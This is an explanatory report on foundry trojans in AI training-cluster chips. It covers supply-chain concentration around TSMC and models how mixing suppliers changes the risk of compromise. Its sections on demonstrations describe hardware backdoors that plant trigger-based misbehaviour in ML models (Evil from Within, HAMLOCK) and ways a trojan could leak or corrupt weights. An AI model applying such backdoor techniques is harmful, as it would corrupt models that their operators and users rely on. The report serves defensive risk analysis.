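# Mixing accelerator, switch and foundry suppliers within one AI training cluster

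## The chips in a training cluster and what a foundry trojan could do

An AI training cluster is a group of computers, often filling a whole data centre, that work together to train one model. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips built for the matrix calculations of training, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Other chips carry data between the accelerators. Most of the companies that design these chips own no factory and send their finished designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), a white paper from the US standards institute, describes reliance on offshore foundries as widespread in the industry and heaviest for the most advanced chips.

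A foundry that secretly altered a chip could place the same hidden fault in thousands of machines. Using chips from several vendors and foundries in the cluster is one possible safeguard. Operators already mix vendors to some extent, mainly for cost and supply reasons. Whether mixing would also contain sabotage depends on what each chip handles and how much of the cluster an altered chip could affect.

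### One training step through the hardware

A training step begins when a server's ordinary processor fetches a batch of data and sends it to the accelerators. Each accelerator stores its share of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in stacks of fast memory beside the processor die. It multiplies the data by the weights, layer by layer, and each layer's output (its activations) becomes the next layer's input. When a layer is too large for one chip, several accelerators each compute part of it and exchange partial results over scale-up links, which are short, very fast connections. The accelerators joined by these links, usually those in one rack, form a scale-up domain. A scale-up switch in the rack forwards the traffic between them.

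A network interface card (NIC) sends data bound for another rack as packets over the scale-out network, which joins servers and racks into a cluster. Switch ASICs, the chips inside the network switches, forward the packets. The NIC at the far end typically writes the data straight into the receiving accelerator's memory. After the batch passes through the last layer, the software measures the error, and the calculation runs backwards through the layers to produce the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each weight needs. The accelerators sum their gradients, update the weights and start again.

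| Chip | Can read | Can alter | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Its share of weights, activations and gradients | Anything it computes or passes on | Its own work, and any job that waits for it |
| Scale-up switch | Traffic inside the rack, unless the accelerators encrypt it | The same traffic, unless the accelerators check it | The scale-up domain |
| NIC | Traffic to and from its server, and often server memory | Packets, and any memory it may write to | Its server's connection to the cluster |
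| Scale-out switch ASIC | Packet addresses, and contents without encryption | Routes and timing, and contents without integrity checks | Every path that runs through it |

Encryption limits what a switch can read, but some switches perform in-network reduction, which means they sum the gradients themselves to save traffic. A switch ordinarily cannot add numbers it cannot read, so the accelerators have to expose the gradients to it.

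The NIC is a bigger security risk than its simple job suggests. Many AI servers use a data processing unit (DPU), a NIC with its own processors and software. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reported a demonstration on an Nvidia platform by the security firm Eclypsium. With access to the DPU, the researchers could, in less than a minute, read and change the server's memory and so alter the answers of the model running there. The attack needed certain security settings switched off, and Nvidia replied that strong memory protections block it. Eclypsium broke in remotely and used no trojan, but a trojan in a DPU would start with the same access. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists accelerators, NICs, DPUs, switches and all their firmware among the parts an operator has to trust, and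 adds that the small number of vendors weakens the buyer's bargaining position.

### How the cluster divides one model

No single accelerator can hold a frontier model, and engineers divide the work in four main ways.

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and processes different data. The groups pool their gradients after each step to keep the copies identical.

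Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, giving each accelerator a slice of every layer. The accelerators have to exchange partial results within each layer, so operators usually keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain.

Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on successive groups of accelerators. Activations travel forward through the groups and gradients travel back. The software splits the batch into small portions so that later groups need not wait for the first to finish the whole batch.

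Expert parallelism suits models whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The experts sit on different accelerators. Each accelerator sends its activations to the chips that hold the chosen experts and gets the results back.

Large runs combine these forms. For example, with tensor parallelism across 8 accelerators and pipeline parallelism across 16 groups, each accelerator holds roughly 1/128 of the weights. An attacker who tampered with one chip would compromise only the chip holding that share. But a foundry that altered the masks, the stencils from which it prints a design, would put the change into every chip printed from them, and those chips could together hold all the weights.

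Accelerators usually pool gradients through an all-reduce, which is a collective operation, meaning a data exchange in which many accelerators take part at once. Suppose N copies of the model compute gradients g₁ to g_N. The all-reduce gives every copy the total G = g₁ + … + g_N, and in the simplest training rule each copy then changes its weights w to w − ηG/N, where η is a small step size. If one accelerator adds an error e to its contribution, every copy receives G + e and makes the same wrong update, off by ηe/N. Averaging makes the error smaller, but because the copies still agree with each other, comparing them does not expose the error. In the common ring version, each accelerator adds its own numbers to a running sum and passes that to a neighbour, so a compromised accelerator can also alter other chips' contributions. An uncompromised chip from a trustworthy foundry will therefore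 apply any error that a compromised chip has added to the total.

### From design to finished chip

*A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors*, from the Indian policy institute Takshashila Institution, names three stages at which someone could feasibly insert a backdoor: design, fabrication, and the final stage of assembly, testing, marking and packaging. For AI chips, it helps to distinguish five parties.

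The designer writes the chip's logic and usually its firmware, and could change anything in either. Switching foundries would not remove such a change, because the new foundry would make the chip from the same design. Some companies also hire a contract designer to turn their logic into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, as Google has done with Broadcom for its TPUs. The contract designer could alter the circuit until it hands over the layout.

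The foundry receives that layout as a file of geometric shapes, makes the masks and processes the silicon wafers. It could add, remove or replace circuitry. It does not normally write the firmware, choose the software or see the model.

The packager cuts the wafer, mounts the die beside its memory and often tests the result. It could tamper with the wiring between dies, add a component, or pass chips that should fail. The memory maker supplies the stacks that hold the weights, and could build a stack that returns changed values. One company may fill more than one of these roles, and some foundries also do the packaging.

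Someone could tamper with chips at a foundry without its management's involvement. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one employee with access to the layout files could swap one small building block of a circuit for another, and that normal production would then build the altered circuit into the chips. An outsider who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry could do the same.

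### Triggers, effects and three kinds of harm

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) defines a hardware trojan as a malicious modification that changes how a circuit behaves in operation. It has a trigger, the condition that sets it off, and a payload, the effect that follows. A foundry trojan is one inserted during fabrication, and it lies dormant until its trigger occurs. Dormancy defeats ordinary testing because a tester is unlikely to meet a rare condition by chance.

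Trippel and colleagues assume that every party except the foundry is honest. A foundry inserting a trojan still cannot enlarge the chip without the customer noticing, and it must fit the extra circuitry into a finished layout and deliver on schedule, usually within about three months. Designers can make this harder by leaving less free space. Trippel and colleagues measured over 60 layouts of three designs protected in this way and found that some defences had no effect and others still left between tens and thousands of possible insertions.

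They also set aside trojans that replace existing circuitry, because in 2019 they knew of none that was both stealthy and controllable. Work by Dorschel and colleagues has since weakened that reason. In electron-microscope images of chips from four manufacturing generations, 90 to 28 nanometres, they found building blocks that look alike but have different logical functions, and the problem was worst in the smallest generation. They used such pairs to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor that their inspection method could not detect. More expensive imaging might expose it, and 28 nanometres is far behind current AI chips, but the trend suggests that inspection gets harder as features shrink. High-resolution inspection also usually destroys the chip, so it can only be done on samples.

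Trippel and colleagues list information leaks, changes to a chip's internal state and denial of service among the possible effects of a foundry trojan. In a training cluster, these effects would mean leaked data such as model weights, corrupted results and stopped chips.

The crudest trojan would simply stop the chip. Training proceeds in lockstep, so one stopped accelerator can hold up an all-reduce and everything that waits for it. Operators handle ordinary failures by replacing the broken machine and restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. But they keep only enough spares for a few failures at a time, and a trojan that stopped thousands of chips in the same hour would leave them without the machines to restart.

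An accelerator holds unencrypted weights but normally has no direct connection to the outside world, so a trojan would have to send stolen data through the NIC and the switches or leak it through a physical signal. Perez and Pagliarini (2021) demonstrated a physical leak on a manufactured chip in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*. They added trojans to four encryption circuits in a finished 65-nanometre layout, had the chip made, and recovered the secret keys from the power consumption of every sample they tested. Mounting the attack took a little over an hour. An encryption key is tiny, however, while the weights of a frontier model run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, so the experiment is more relevant to stealing a key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights than to smuggling out the weights themselves.

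Corruption covers a wider range, from errors that merely waste a training run to a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen input appears. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists both model corruption and backdoor insertion among what a trojan in a GPU or TPU could enable. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, that makes an accelerator's arithmetic units wear out early, so the chips pass the vendor's tests but produce errors later, in use.

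### Demonstrations on machine-learning accelerators

Two research projects have gone furthest in showing targeted corruption on AI hardware. Both attack inference, which means running a finished model, rather than training.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a trojan in a commercial accelerator design, the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU (deep learning processing unit). They ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. The trojan targeted a model that classifies images of traffic signs. It replaced 30 of the model's weights (0.069%) inside the accelerator, so any check of the model stored outside it found nothing wrong. The model then classified stop signs with a particular visual pattern as right-of-way signs in 78.15% of cases. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

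In the April 2023 preprint by Warnecke and colleagues, the attacker alters the chip's design before manufacturing, and no foundry took part. Warnecke and colleagues argue that the method would carry over to fixed chips and that Google's TPU has a similar architecture, but they did not test either. Chips usually exist before the models that will run on them, so a foundry using this trojan would still need someone to obtain the trained model later and load the replacement weights into the deployed chip. Warnecke and colleagues consider that within reach of states and multinational corporations.

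*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) splits the backdoor between model and chip. Slight changes to the model make up to three of its neurons respond unusually strongly to a trigger pattern, and a small circuit added to the chip detects the response and forces the wrong answer. The researchers tested the attack on three image classifiers (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) using four standard image datasets. The simplest version sent every triggered image to the attacker's chosen class, and the three-neuron version sent 93% to 100% of them there. Without the altered hardware the rate stayed below 1%, which is why scans of the model alone missed the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

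Amgain and colleagues estimated the overhead with commercial design software for a 45-nanometre process, without manufacturing a chip. They found at most 0.10% more area and 3.39% more power. The 3.39% figure comes from a very small host circuit. The added circuit has a fixed size of about 100 square micrometres at most, so it would take up less than a millionth of a data-centre accelerator of several hundred square millimetres.

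The attacker in HAMLOCK changes both the chip and the model's weights. On an accelerator that runs many models, the attacker also steers the software that assigns work to the hardware. A foundry supplying a frontier cluster would need an accomplice to change the weights and steer that software. Amgain and colleagues also exclude GPUs, since they study low-power devices. One of them, Swarup Bhunia, expects the mechanism to extend to language models and, in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, described that as ongoing work.

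During training, the weights change at every step, so an attacker cannot prepare replacements for particular values in advance. But an attacker who only wanted to spoil the run would not need that precision.

### Confirmed cases, and the proposal

A short search in October 2026 (two web queries, one news query and one preprint query) found no publicly confirmed foundry trojan in an AI accelerator, which is only weak evidence that none exists. Amgain and colleagues say nobody has observed widespread incidents in deep-learning accelerators. They cite documented silicon backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure boot modules, but don't attribute either to a foundry. John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that there are no openly documented cases of malicious implants, but warned that the hardware industry is much more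 tight-lipped than the software industry.

The best-known public accusation is against a chip designer, Nvidia. In July 2025 a Chinese agency alleged that the company's H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia's chief security officer replied in August that its GPUs have none, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips*.

The proposed safeguard is meant to limit what a foundry trojan could do. An operator would buy accelerators, NICs and switches from several suppliers, and arrange them so that no single foundry's chips reach every copy of the weights, every route out of the cluster and every result. A trojan from one foundry would then stop, expose or spoil only part of the cluster and leave the rest usable. This works only if the suppliers use different foundries and the compromised part can't pass on its errors, but an all-reduce across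 the whole cluster would spread them.

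## How many separate foundries stand behind the different brands

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) probably makes the training accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. If so, a cluster that mixed all four brands could still be vulnerable to a trojan from a single foundry. The evidence that TSMC makes these chips is firm for AMD and less direct for the others.

PolicyRisk, a site that collects statements from company filings, quotes AMD as saying it relies on TSMC for all its processor and GPU wafers at 7 nanometres or smaller. That includes the wafers for its current accelerators. In its annual report for 2025, AMD also names three other foundries, GlobalFoundries, UMC and Samsung, but it uses them for older processes or for programmable logic chips.

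Nvidia listed both TSMC and Samsung as foundries in its annual report of February 2026, but did not state which chips each one makes. The Russian trade report *Samsung может получить контракты на производство 2-нанометровых процессоров Amazon Graviton 6* (2026) gives an industry estimate that Nvidia may take 55 to 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output. 아시아투데이's *삼성 파운드리, 테슬라 AI5 양산 임박…美 테일러 팹 연말 가동 전망* identifies Samsung's work for Nvidia as a self-driving chip. Nvidia's large training GPUs therefore most likely come from TSMC.

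TSMC probably also makes the cloud companies' own accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, Meta's MTIA and Amazon's Trainium, because it makes most or all of the chips for the contract designers involved. None of the sources cited here names the foundry for those products directly. Broadcom develops AI chips with Google, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, according to the company directory Komachine. Medici List, which summarises company filings, puts TSMC's share of Broadcom's wafers at about 95% in fiscal 2025. Investor notes from Dolphin Research name Amazon as the customer for the main custom accelerator of Marvell, the other large contract designer. An anonymous company profile, Sectally's *MRVL · Marvell Technology*, reports that TSMC makes all of Marvell's custom chips.

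The table is current as of late November 2026. A question mark means the entry is inferred, and a dash means it is unchecked, not that the supplier is secret. The packagers listed are those each company uses across its whole product range.

| Designer and chip | Contract designer | Foundry | Packager | Memory maker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerators** | | | | | |
| Nvidia GPUs | — | TSMC? | TSMC? (CoWoS process) | SK hynix, Micron, Samsung | Nvidia, Feb 2026 |
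| AMD Instinct | — | TSMC | Tongfu joint ventures, SPIL, KYEC | — | AMD, fiscal 2025; PolicyRisk |
| Google TPU | Broadcom; Marvell? | TSMC? | — | — | Komachine, undated; Sectally, 2026 |
| AWS Trainium | Marvell? | TSMC? | — | — | Dolphin Research, 2026 |
| Microsoft Maia | — | — | — | — | — |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom? | TSMC? | — | — | Komachine, undated |
| Huawei Ascend | — | — | — | — | — |
| **Switch ASICs** | | | | | |
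| Nvidia | — | TSMC or Samsung | — | — | Nvidia, Feb 2026 |
| Broadcom | — | TSMC? | TSMC, ASE, Foxconn, Amkor, SPIL | — | Medici List, fiscal 2025 |
| Marvell | — | TSMC? | — | — | Sectally, 2026 |
| Cisco | — | — | — | — | — |
| **NICs** | | | | | |
| Nvidia | — | TSMC or Samsung | — | — | Nvidia, Feb 2026 |
| AMD Pensando | — | TSMC? | Tongfu joint ventures, SPIL, KYEC | — | AMD, fiscal 2025 |
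| Broadcom | — | TSMC? | TSMC, ASE, Foxconn, Amkor, SPIL | — | Medici List, fiscal 2025 |

Huawei is the most likely of the designers to use a different foundry, because US export controls have pushed Chinese chip companies towards domestic ones such as SMIC. A second PolicyRisk page partly supports the inference that TSMC makes Marvell's switches. Marvell discloses that outside foundries in Taiwan make most of its products, but it doesn't name TSMC.

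Nvidia alone can fill nearly every position in a cluster. Its Rubin generation includes the Rubin GPU, the NVLink 6 switch for the rack, the Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch, and the ConnectX-9 and BlueField-4 network cards, according to Network World. Replacing some of these with Broadcom or AMD parts would increase the number of companies designing the cluster's chips, but not necessarily the number of foundries making them.

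### Counting independent foundries

Counting brands overstates the choice, and counting foundries can overstate it too, if one of them makes only a few of the chips. A better measure weights each foundry by its share. If foundry i makes a share sᵢ of the chips, the effective number of foundries is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

Competition authorities use the sum in the denominator, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is.

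Suppose a cluster has equal numbers of accelerators from four brands, all of which use TSMC. The effective number of suppliers, N, is 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4 by brand but 1/1² = 1 by foundry, because TSMC's share is 100%.

Suppose the operator buys 80% of its accelerators from brands that use one foundry and 20% from brands that use another. The squared shares are 0.64 and 0.04, so N = 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Raising the second foundry's share to 30% gives about 1.7, and an even split gives 2. If the second foundry makes only 5% of the chips, N is about 1.1, barely above the value of 1 for a single foundry.

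The operator should do this calculation separately for accelerators, switches and NICs. If a cluster splits its accelerators evenly between two foundries but buys every NIC from one of them, the count is 2 for accelerators and 1 for NICs. Averaging these to 1.5 would hide the fact that a trojan in the NICs could reach every server.

World market shares give a rough idea of how much choice an ordinary buyer has among foundries. *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다* (조) gives TSMC 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 5.9%. If many small companies share the rest, N is about 1.9. But that market includes phone chips and old processes, where TSMC has more competitors. For the accelerators in a training cluster, N is probably closer to 1.

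Whether two factories count as one foundry also depends on the attacker. TSMC has factories in Taiwan and Arizona, and someone tampering with wafers inside one might not be able to reach the other. If TSMC's management ordered the tampering, or an employee altered layout files that both factories use, they would count as one. N describes only how the purchases are divided, not the probability of harm, which depends on what each attacker wants to do.

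### Packaging and memory

Even if two brands used different foundries, one supplier or event could still compromise both. A shared packaging supplier is an obvious candidate. Nvidia uses CoWoS, a TSMC process that places the processor die and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of wiring, so TSMC may both make and package the same accelerator. AMD sends wafers to outside packagers, including SPIL, which also works for Broadcom. Hon Hai (Foxconn) assembles and tests Nvidia's final products and also appears on Broadcom's supplier list. The companies do not state which packager handles which chip, so the overlap is a possibility to check with the vendor, and the operator cannot assume that different brands use different packaging plants.

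Intel offers an alternative for packaging. Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* reports that in November 2026 Intel named Microsoft as the first public customer for EMIB, its technology for connecting several dies in one package. Moving the packaging to Intel would remove one shared supplier, but it would not protect against a trojan already in a die that TSMC had made.

Memory supply is even more concentrated. Accelerators hold model weights in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia buys memory from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung, the three companies that dominate HBM production. It has also announced a multiyear partnership with SK hynix on next-generation memory, according to its August 2026 results. Competing accelerators also need HBM. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two GPUs that Meta uses for training,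 Nvidia's B200, with 180 GB of HBM3e, and AMD's MI350X, with 288 GB of HBM3e.

Buying from all three memory makers may also give less independence in future. Each HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor. Samsung is moving its base dies from a 4-nanometre to a 2-nanometre process, according to The Korea Herald's *Tesla AI5 milestone boosts Samsung's foundry hopes*, so making them now requires an advanced foundry. DonanımHaber's *AMD'den Samsung'a büyük sipariş* repeats a Korean newspaper's claim that Nvidia has asked all three memory makers to have TSMC produce the base dies for NVHBM, a planned memory type. NVHBM would also move the memory controller, which manages reads and writes, from the GPU into the base die.

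If that happens, the memory cells would come from three companies, but every weight would pass through a TSMC chip on its way to the processor. The same article reports that Samsung intends to make base dies for AMD and Nvidia at a second plant in Taylor, Texas, from 2030, so one factory could supply two competing accelerator brands. Neither plan has official confirmation.

### Shared tools, circuit blocks and contract designers

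Some shared suppliers are involved before a design reaches any foundry. A few companies sell most of the specialised software that engineers use to turn a chip's logic into a physical layout. One of them, Cadence, helps Samsung adapt its 2-nanometre process for high-performance chips. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, uses Cadence's tools for its next Graviton server processors, according to the Russian report *Samsung может получить контракты на производство 2-нанометровых процессоров Amazon Graviton 6*. A tampered version of such a tool could alter several companies' designs, and each foundry would then manufacture the altered design.

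Licensed circuit blocks carry a similar risk. Chip companies often buy finished blocks, such as memory controllers or the circuits that drive fast links, instead of designing them. If two brands license the same compromised block, both will have the fault, whichever foundries they use. AMD discloses that it licenses outside technology but doesn't name the suppliers. Sometimes the supplier is a competitor. Sectally reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell in March 2026 and opened its NVLink technology to Marvell's custom accelerators. A customer that designed its own chip to depend less on Nvidia could end up with Nvidia circuitry in the link to the rest of the rack.

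Contract designers have wider access than the supplier of a single block, because they handle the whole layout. Broadcom does this work for several competing AI companies, and Komachine credits it with about 80% of the Ethernet switching market. An operator with TPUs and Broadcom switches would therefore have Broadcom's engineering in both the accelerators and the network between them.

Marvell is smaller but growing quickly. The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped* estimates that Marvell's custom AI accelerator revenue rose from $413 million in fiscal 2024 to about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Dolphin Research expects a second large cloud customer's chip to enter mass production in fiscal 2028. An anonymous Sectally page says Marvell has also won some work on Google's TPUs, a claim that needs better confirmation. If true, Google would rely less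 on Broadcom but would share a contract designer with Amazon.

### Orders that could bring in a second foundry

Samsung and Intel are the main candidates for a second source of advanced AI chips. Many announcements about them describe plans rather than chips a buyer can install, so the stage of each order matters more than the number of announcements.

Samsung mass-produces Tesla's AI4 on a 7-nanometre line in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, according to 아시아투데이. AI4 runs Tesla's self-driving software, and operators don't put it in training clusters. Samsung has also signed a contract to make the later AI6, worth 22.76 trillion won according to ZDNet Korea's *테슬라, "AI6는 삼성, AI6.5는 TSMC"...차세대 2나노 칩도 이원화*. The Korea Herald converts the value to roughly $15.6 billion and gives 2033 as the end date. Tesla also plans a module called Dojo3, which would join dozens of AI6 chips in one package. None of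 these products is yet a training accelerator that other companies can buy.

The rest of Samsung's AI orders are at an earlier stage. 조 reports that in July 2026 the company told investors it had won 2-nanometre projects from an unnamed major cloud provider and unnamed AI customers, and had begun design work. 조 also reports that Samsung's yield on this process, the proportion of chips that work, is approaching 60%. Low yield is particularly costly for AI accelerators because their large dies are more likely to contain a defect.

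Anthropic is the best-known rumoured customer of Samsung's foundry. Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, describes a contract for Samsung to make the AI developer's own chip. 钟 (2026), in *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺*, repeats the claim but also cites reporting from the same month that the chip was still in early planning and had not entered detailed design. DonanımHaber's *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir* reports that Broadcom is handling the design and that the first run would be about 200,000 chips. If all of this is right, the chip would have the same contract designer as the TPU, Broadcom, but a different foundry.

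It would be more useful to cluster operators if Google used Samsung for part of its TPU production, which 钟 says it is considering. TPUs already train large models, so a Samsung-made TPU would be a real second source. 钟 also cites a report that Samsung's backlog of 2-nanometre orders, worth nearly 50 trillion won, already includes TPUs. That would mean Google has gone beyond considering it, but the article gives no contract or volume for the TPU. There are also rumours that Samsung might start making Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3 in 2028, but these are ordinary server processors, not accelerators.

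Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced on 18 November 2026 that the company had signed the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process. Intel later specified a variant, 18A-P, which entered low-volume trial production in June. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) points out that the claim rests on a remark at a conference, with no filing, contract value or customer name. Trade reports from October 2025 named Intel as the maker of Microsoft's Maia 2 accelerator, on 18A or 18A-P, but Intel neither confirmed nor denied them.

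Intel announced Microsoft's packaging agreement on the same day, but *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) treats it as separate from the 18A-P contract and adds that Intel has given no production date or volume. A Maia chip from Intel's foundry remains unconfirmed.

Buyers want capacity and secure supply. 钟 reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre lines are fully booked until 2028 or 2029, and the Russian report puts unmet demand for 3-nanometre wafers at about 600,000 in 2026. The same orders could still help protect against foundry trojans, but the shortage limits an operator's choice. A buyer that takes whatever capacity is available may end up with an 80/20 or 95/5 split when it would have preferred an even one.

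### Making one design at two foundries

Tesla's AI5 is the clearest current case of one AI chip going to two foundries, though it is only a precedent for training accelerators because it is made for cars and robots. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that Tesla had finished the design and that both Samsung and TSMC would make it. The two versions differ slightly because, in his words, the companies "translate designs to physical form differently" (The Korea Times, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, 2026).

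The versions reached the foundries at different times. 아시아투데이 took the April announcement to refer to TSMC's version, and a Samsung engineer posted in July that Samsung's had reached tape-out, the point at which a finished layout goes to manufacturing. He deleted the post after news outlets picked it up. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, also puts Samsung's tape-out several months after TSMC's. 아시아투데이 expected Samsung's plant in Taylor to start initial operation at the end of 2026 and volume production in 2027. Tesla's AI6 does not extend the precedent very far, because Samsung will make AI6 and TSMC will make an upgraded chip, AI6.5.

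Making a second version of a chip for another foundry takes time because a foundry cannot use another foundry's layout. Software translates code describing the chip's logic into small standard circuits called cells, such as gates and storage elements, from a library for one manufacturing process. It then places these cells, which together contain billions of transistors, on the die and routes the wires between them. At another foundry, the cells have different sizes and speeds, the wiring layers have different rules, and the memory blocks have different shapes. Engineers have to choose new cells, place and route them again, and check that signals still arrive on time and that the chip stays within its power limit.

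Circuits that depend closely on the behaviour of individual transistors need more work. These include the interfaces to HBM and to other accelerators, which the designer may have to redesign or license again for the new process. The new layout then needs its own masks, sample chips and tests before volume production. If the first samples contain a serious mistake, the designer has to correct the layout and pay for at least some new masks.

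Tesla has not disclosed what the second version of AI5 cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the second layout, masks and testing cost $200 million. That would add $1,000 to each chip if spread over the 200,000 in Anthropic's rumoured first run, but $100 if spread over two million. Musk expects AI5 to be one of the most produced AI chips ever, and at that volume a second version would be much easier to justify than for a small operator's custom accelerator.

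But both versions of such a chip can run the same programs, whereas adding another vendor usually means rewriting and retuning code. Meta has done that work to run Nvidia and AMD GPUs alongside its own MTIA chips. Zhang and colleagues say it did so to lower costs, make its supply chain more resilient and better match models to hardware. They do not test whether the mix would limit the effects of a trojan. Meta's GPUs come from two designers but probably from one foundry, so it has two sets of software to maintain and an effective foundry count close to 1.

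A single chip design split evenly between TSMC and Samsung would give a foundry count of 2 with one set of software. The split would protect against a change one foundry made during fabrication, but not against a change already in the original logic.

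## How supplier diversity changes the odds of harm

The odds of harm depend on how an operator divides its purchases, how likely each foundry is to have altered its chips, and how many foundries an attacker needs. A small probability model lets us examine these factors separately. The percentages below only illustrate the arithmetic. Estimates of real risk would have little basis, because no foundry trojan has been confirmed in an AI accelerator.

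### Independent foundries

Suppose an operator buys equal numbers of accelerators from k foundries. Each foundry has a probability p of being compromised, meaning that its chips carry a trojan, and the foundries are independent of each other. The probability that all k are honest is (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one compromised) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(all compromised) = pᵏ.

If each foundry independently has a probability p = 5% of being compromised, using three foundries instead of one raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 5% to 14.3%, while the chance that all are compromised falls from 5% to 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. When p is small, the chance of at least one compromise is roughly p times the number of foundries, so using three nearly triples it.

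Splitting purchases equally among k foundries leaves the expected share of compromised chips at p, because each foundry contributes p/k. But the variance of the compromised share is p(1 − p)/k, so using three foundries instead of one cuts it to a third. With p = 5%, the standard deviation falls from about 22 percentage points to about 13. If purchases are unequal, the effective number of foundries, N, replaces k in the variance formula. An 80/20 split therefore reduces the variance by about a third, while an even split between two foundries would halve it.

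*Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, by Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, similarly treats diverse software as a way to reduce risk when nobody can be sure how dependable the finished product will be. A smaller variance is useful mainly when large losses are disproportionately bad. If damage grew in proportion to the number of compromised chips, the average damage would be the same with one foundry or ten. But an operator that could finish a training run on two-thirds of its accelerators, and could do nothing with none, should prefer the smaller variance.

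The expected share of compromised chips stays the same only if the foundries are equally likely to be compromised. If the operator moved half its purchases from a foundry with a 5% chance of compromise to one with a 20% chance, that share would rise from 5% to 12.5%. The chance of losing the whole cluster would still fall from 5% to 1%.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) defends putting probabilities on deliberate acts, which some security specialists object to. It argues that the attacker may know what is coming but the defender does not, and that probability can express the defender's strength of belief about a one-off event. Littlewood and Strigini accept that past data are almost no help in estimating the chance of a single attack by a hostile government, but they think probabilities are useful for comparing designs, because a comparison can hold over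 a wide range of inputs. At p = 1%, three foundries give about a 3.0% chance of at least one compromise and a 0.0001% chance of all three. At p = 20%, the figures are 48.8% and 0.8%. In both cases, using three foundries instead of one makes it more likely that at least one is compromised and less likely that all are.

### Causes that several foundries share

Competing brands may share design tools, licensed circuit blocks or packagers, so it is optimistic to assume that compromises of their chips are independent. A common cause is one event or shared supplier that compromises several vendors' chips together.

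Suppose there is a 1% chance of a common cause that affects all three foundries' chips, and each foundry also has its own separate 4% chance of compromise. Each foundry's total risk is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.96 = 4.96%, almost the same as before. For the group,

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.96³ ≈ 12.4%

P(all three) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04³ ≈ 1.0%.

The probability of total compromise is now 1.0%, about 80 times what it was with independent foundries, although no single foundry has become less trustworthy. Nearly all of that probability comes from the common cause, and three separate compromises contribute only about 0.006 percentage points. Adding more foundries would make almost no difference if the same cause could reach them too, so the operator would gain more by removing the shared supplier.

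Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of each component's failure probability that comes from common causes, about a fifth in this example. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual page, describes it as the most basic model of its kind because it assumes a common cause disables every component in the group. According to O'Reilly's *Risk Assessment*, a textbook, the safety standard IEC 61508 suggests the model for calculating how likely a safety system is to fail when needed.

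In practice, a common cause may affect only some of the suppliers. Suppose the 1% cause affects two of the foundries, perhaps through a shared packager, and the third has an unrelated 5% risk. The chance that all three are compromised is (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04²) × 0.05, or about 0.06%. Adding one supplier outside the shared chain therefore reduces the risk of total compromise far more than adding several inside it.

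Deciding which components belong in the same group takes judgement. The nuclear industry has led the work on this, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, and it is cautious about treating different brands as independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) models the risk that a plant's emergency diesel generators all fail together. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* recommends keeping generators from different manufacturers in one group in most cases, because they usually still share an environment and maintenance practices. It adds that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design". It also mentions a 1998 event in which the packing, a type of seal that both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps at one plant contained, failed in both kinds of pump despite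 their different drives.

### How many foundries an attacker needs

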